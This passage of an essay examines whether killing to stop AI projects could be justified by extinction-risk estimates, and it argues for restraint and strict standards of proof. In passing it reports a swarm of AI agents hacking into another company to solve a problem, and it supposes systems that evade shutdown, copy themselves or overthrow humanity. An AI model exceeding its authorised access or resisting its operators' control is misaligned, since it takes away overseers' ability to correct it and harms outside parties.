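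In late 2025 Alexander Saeri, Peter Slattery and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk over three rounds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) they report that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. The paper's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a stock market crash could qualify even if nobody died.

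Estimates of literal extinction are usually much lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause it by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually accurate record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 percent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why extinction is so hard to cause. Even if a process wrecked every government and economy, something else would still have to kill the survivors, although a sufficiently lethal process might kill everyone without first causing a collapse.

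People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 percent for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10 percent. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called this "not unreasonable".

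Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Hubinger was giving a personal view and thought the risk from current models was low. Other coverage shortened his timeframe from ten years to about four. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, wrote "by 2030". The difference matters more for the doctrine of supreme emergency than for most news stories because the doctrine depends on how close the danger is.

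### Why each side discounts the other's numbers

Sceptics complain that nobody has data to support these probabilities. A weather forecaster can check a 10 percent chance of rain against how often it rained on many similar days, but nobody can do this for superintelligence. Shendruk thinks the percentage gives a wild claim a false air of authority. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily make a virus that wiped out humanity, because each stage of the work can go wrong.

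Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the same charge against Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. They say the two can explain away any friendly behaviour by current models as role-playing, just as a suspicious person could treat a colleague's home-made cookies as a plot to poison the office. Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. Ball suspects the alarmists' motives too, since calling a product dangerous enough to end humanity makes its inventors look like geniuses. That motive may explain why some people make the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

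Believers reply that an argument can be sound before anyone can test its conclusion. One reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* observed that some dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so its absence from weaker ones proves little. Believers also distrust low estimates from superforecasters, who earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a few years. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed may know machine learning well without having studied its dangers. The survey also probably under-represents people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less.

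People at these companies are not a neutral sample either, since those who expect AI to become enormously powerful have more reason to join. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about such selection effects and about the wording of questions. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 56 years later, 2098, though the two events are nearly the same. These researchers' estimates of extinction risk deserve similar caution.

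Part of the disagreement comes from multiplying uncertain judgements. Kraus lists three open questions: how hard it is to give a superintelligence safe goals, whether one with bad goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what people will do before anyone builds it. Someone who gives the worrying answer to each question a 90 percent chance arrives at a combined probability of 73 percent. At 50 percent each, the result is 12.5 percent, and at 10 percent it is 0.1 percent. The questions overlap, so these figures are not very reliable, but they show how ordinary differences of judgement can lead to very different estimates.

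More discussion may do little to narrow the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them examine each other's reasons. Afterwards, the median participant in the worried group still gave a 32 percent chance that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100, whatever the cause, compared with 1 percent for the median sceptic. Asking AI models does not resolve the disagreement either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. Developers train such models on what people have written, including reports of earlier surveys, so agreement among the models adds little evidence.

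These estimates do justify strong precautions. One of Hanania's readers thought that a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance called for much the same policies. This is right for rules on testing, or even a pause in development, since nobody would license a power station that had a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. But the difference matters a great deal for a policy of killing people. Using a low estimate to argue against restrictions can also be circular. As other readers pointed out, a forecaster may give a low figure because he expects governments to restrict AI.

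### The harm that will happen and the expected harm

A threshold deontologist permits killing the innocent when the alternative is bad enough. "Bad enough" can refer to the harm that will in fact happen or to the expected harm, weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* introduces the difference with an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure him and the other would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Either B or C would produce the best outcome, but she plainly ought to choose A.

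The doctor's case suggests that a rule for making decisions has to use the evidence available at the time. If the threshold concerned only actual harm, destroying a lethal AI project would be right and destroying a harmless one would be murder, even if the two looked identical beforehand. Such a threshold would give a minister no guidance, though it might be a sensible way for historians to judge the results.

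The expected-harm view does give guidance. Suppose, as before, that killing one innocent person is as bad as letting a thousand die. The table shows how many innocent people an attack could kill and still be justified on this view, if we count only the eight billion people now alive.

| Chance of extinction without an attack | Expected deaths | Permitted killings if the attack removes the whole danger | Permitted killings if it removes a tenth of the danger |
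|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 4 million | 400,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 80 | 8 |

An attack that would kill 10,000 people and remove the whole danger is therefore permissible at 50 percent and at 1 percent, but not at 0.001 percent. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, it would be permissible only at 50 percent. Counting the people who might live in the distant future would make it permissible in every row. So would a rule based on how bad the disaster would be, regardless of its probability.

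The survey answers make this view hard to apply. A fully effective attack could permissibly kill 80,000 people at the lower quartile of 1 percent and two million at the upper quartile of 25 percent, a 25-fold difference even within the middle half of expert opinion. Using the mean does not remove the problem, because a minority of very high answers pulls it well above the median. The researchers with the highest estimates would then have the most influence over how many people may be killed.

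A more basic moral objection is that an attack kills its victims with near certainty, while its benefit is only a chance. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, in 99 cases out of 100 the attackers kill 80,000 people to prevent something that would never have happened. A utilitarian can compare this with fire insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn, but a householder buys insurance with his own money, whereas the attackers would sacrifice other people's lives.

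We could avoid this by requiring both a terrible harm and a high probability, as Bostrom did in 2002 and as Walzer does by refusing to multiply the two. Only a risk near 50 percent could then qualify. But small risks add up. If humanity faced a hundred independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent. Ignoring every 1 percent risk would therefore be disastrous, but a rule against killing people over such a risk is easier to defend, because it still lets us reduce the risk in other ways.

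### Absolute rules when the facts are uncertain

Even an absolutist, who holds that no amount of expected harm could make murder permissible, has to decide what to do when he doesn't know whether an act would be murder. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) discusses a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, who can be saved only by shooting him. Many absolutists would allow us to stop him if he is doing it deliberately, because he is then a murderer, but if he has no idea of the danger, he is innocent.

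If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the police could never shoot a gunman, because there is always some chance that they have misunderstood. But the ban would almost never apply if it required certainty that the person was innocent. The natural compromise is to allow shooting above some threshold of confidence, such as being at least 95 percent sure that the skier is guilty.

Jackson and Smith object that using a probability threshold leads to contradictory advice. Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and we are 96 percent sure of each one's guilt, which is enough to meet the threshold. If we consider the skiers separately, we may shoot each of them. But if their guilt is independent, the chance that both are guilty is only 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent, which is below the threshold, so we may not shoot both.

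Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008), reply that moral constraints protect individual people. Each skier can demand strong evidence of his own guilt before we shoot him, but the two have no further claim as a pair. On this view, we may therefore shoot both. But if we shot a thousand such skiers, we should expect to kill about 40 innocent people. Criminal courts accept something similar, since they convict each defendant on strong evidence even though some convictions in every large group will be mistaken. Unlike a shooting, however, a mistaken imprisonment can be ended.

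Seth Lazar, in *In Dubious Battle*, rejects thresholds and instead brings the ethics of killing into decision theory, the study of choice under risk. On his view, the reason against a killing grows stronger as the probability that it is wrong rises, with no sudden change at 95 percent. This avoids the puzzle about the two skiers, but it also gives up what attracts people to absolutism, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any risk of murder. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024) discuss a related problem in *Absolutism and its Limits*. Many philosophers think that saving one life matters more than preventing any number of minor ailments, but it is unclear how they should compare such ailments with a small risk to a life. People accept such a risk when they drive to the chemist for headache pills.

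This does little to help someone who wants to attack an AI company. Jackson and Smith's problem arises from doubt about whether the victim is innocent, but there is no serious doubt that a guard at a data centre, or a child in the house of an AI executive, is innocent. An absolutist can forbid deliberately killing them whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 99 percent.

The executive is a harder case because his responsibility depends on the disputed forecast. If his project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, there is a 90 percent chance that he threatens nobody's life. One could reply that we may forcibly stop a man who plays Russian roulette with someone else's head, even though the chamber is probably empty. This is a good reply, since imposing a serious risk can itself be wrong. But nobody can calculate the risk of the executive's project as they could with a revolver,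 and he may sincerely and reasonably believe that the project is harmless.

### The unilateralist's curse

Many governments, and vastly more individuals, could each decide to attack based on an uncertain estimate. In a 2016 article, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people with good intentions can each take a step that affects everyone, and each estimates, with some error, whether it would do more good than harm. If they each act on their own estimates, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act first, as Ord warned. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction has often overvalued the prize.

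Suppose, as before, that ten governments each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging force necessary, this time against a harmless AI project. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which leaves a 65 percent chance of an attack. To bring this down to 10 percent, each government would have to cut its error rate to about 1 percent.

The curse is worst for private violence because there are so many potential attackers. In a September 2026 Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, which The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises, 17 percent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, equivalent to about 45 million adults nationwide. Many were probably just expressing unease, and nearly all would never hurt anyone. But if even one in ten million of them acted on the belief, there would be four or five attacks.

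Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position should defer to the group to some extent. They can discuss the evidence and decide together. If they cannot communicate, each can require stronger evidence before acting than he would if he alone were able to act. If nine capable governments have studied a project and left it alone, the tenth should consider that it may have misread the evidence. But some of the nine may have thought the project dangerous and held back because they feared retaliation or hoped that someone else would act.

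### False alarms and missed warnings

Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but makes a real danger easier to miss. Suppose that each of the ten governments has a 70 percent chance of recognising a lethal project and still has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless one for lethal. The table shows the results under different rules, again assuming that the governments' errors are independent.

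| Governments that must agree before an attack | Chance of attacking a harmless project | Chance of attacking a lethal project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three | 7% | 99.8% |
| At least six | 0.015% | 85% |
| All ten | One in ten billion | 3% |

The table shows that an intermediate threshold works better than either extreme. Letting any one government act alone leads to attacks on harmless projects most of the time, while requiring unanimity leaves a lethal project standing 97 percent of the time, because any one government can block the others. Requiring three governments to agree removes most of the false alarms and misses almost no lethal projects. Real governments would not have such uniform error rates, but an intermediate threshold still works better as long as they form their judgements separately.

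The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common the danger is. If 10 of 1,000 AI projects were lethal, a single government with the same error rates would correctly identify seven of them, but would also raise the alarm over 99 of the 990 harmless ones. About 93 percent of its alarms would be false, even though it judged most projects correctly. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, faced a warning of this kind when his computers indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. He thought a real attack would involve far more and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the satellite warning system.

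Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this caution assumes that waiting is safe. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they distinguish the time before an AI system is powerful enough to kill everyone from the time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to "work after the gap, on the first try". On this view, we would get proof that a system is lethal only once it was killing people. If we spread Hubinger's 10 percent evenly over ten years, each year of waiting carries a risk of about 1 percent, or 80 million expected deaths.

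Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp gap. They think AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages, in which they can resist control in some situations but not others, and developers will notice problems and correct them. Later events partly support both sides. In the summer of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, a swarm of 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. This was a visible warning well short of catastrophe, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but it happened at one of the companies that had done most to make its models obey. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that shortly afterwards the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

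Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the gap, their argument supports early action more than it supports killing. A government can inspect laboratories, limit chips or pause training without conclusive evidence, because it can lift those measures if the fear proves unfounded, whereas deaths from bombing are irreversible. The figure of 80 million expected deaths a year also measures the harm of waiting accurately only if an attack would remove the danger. An attack that delayed superintelligence by a few months would mostly postpone those deaths.

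### What safeguards could fix

The most direct remedy for the unilateralist's curse is a collective decision, which MIRI's Article XII does not require, since any single member may attack. But voting helps only when the voters' errors are reasonably independent. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, several intelligence services believed that Saddam Hussein had chemical or biological weapons. They had shared sources and assumptions, including the claims of an Iraqi defector in Germany who later admitted to lying. Ten governments that relied on the same informant would in effect be making a single judgement. A group can also consist of allies who all benefit from the attack, or include a member who blocks action to protect its own AI industry.

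Publishing the evidence would let outsiders find mistakes that a group of allies had missed, make pretexts harder to sustain, and give the accused a chance to answer. But some evidence would reveal how to build a dangerous system or expose the spies who found it, which limits what can be published. Publication would not produce agreement either. The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could see each other's arguments and still differed by a factor of 32.

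Independent reviewers could see the secret evidence and would have less to gain from an attack. They would be hard to choose, because a panel drawn from the most worried quarter of AI researchers would start with a risk estimate of 25 percent or more, and one drawn from the least worried quarter would start with 1 percent or less. The panel should include both groups, and an attack should need the support of at least some of the sceptics. The panel would also need the power to block an attack. In the months before the invasion of Iraq, United Nations inspectors carried out hundreds of inspections and found no stockpiles. They were right, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

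A separate problem is that people move too easily from "this might kill everyone" to "we may kill to stop it". A higher standard of proof for irreversible acts would address this. Courts will usually order someone to pay damages if his fault is more likely than not, but they require proof beyond reasonable doubt to send him to prison. Similarly, a modest probability of extinction could be enough to justify a pause in AI development, while a strike could require a much stronger case. A strict standard will sometimes prevent people from stopping a real danger. Anyone who supports it has to accept that, as we accept that some guilty defendants go free, although here a mistake could kill everyone.

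Before killing anyone, a government should have to meet the standard of proof for three claims: that this particular project is likely to be lethal, that an attack would stop it, and that nothing milder would. A survey of what researchers think about AI in general cannot establish any of these. Evidence about the project itself might, such as records showing that its system had repeatedly evaded its operators' attempts to shut it down and was copying itself to other computers. But no standard of proof can restrain a person who is already certain and answers to nobody. The only safeguards against such a person are ordinary ones, such as the police and friends who notice that something is wrong.
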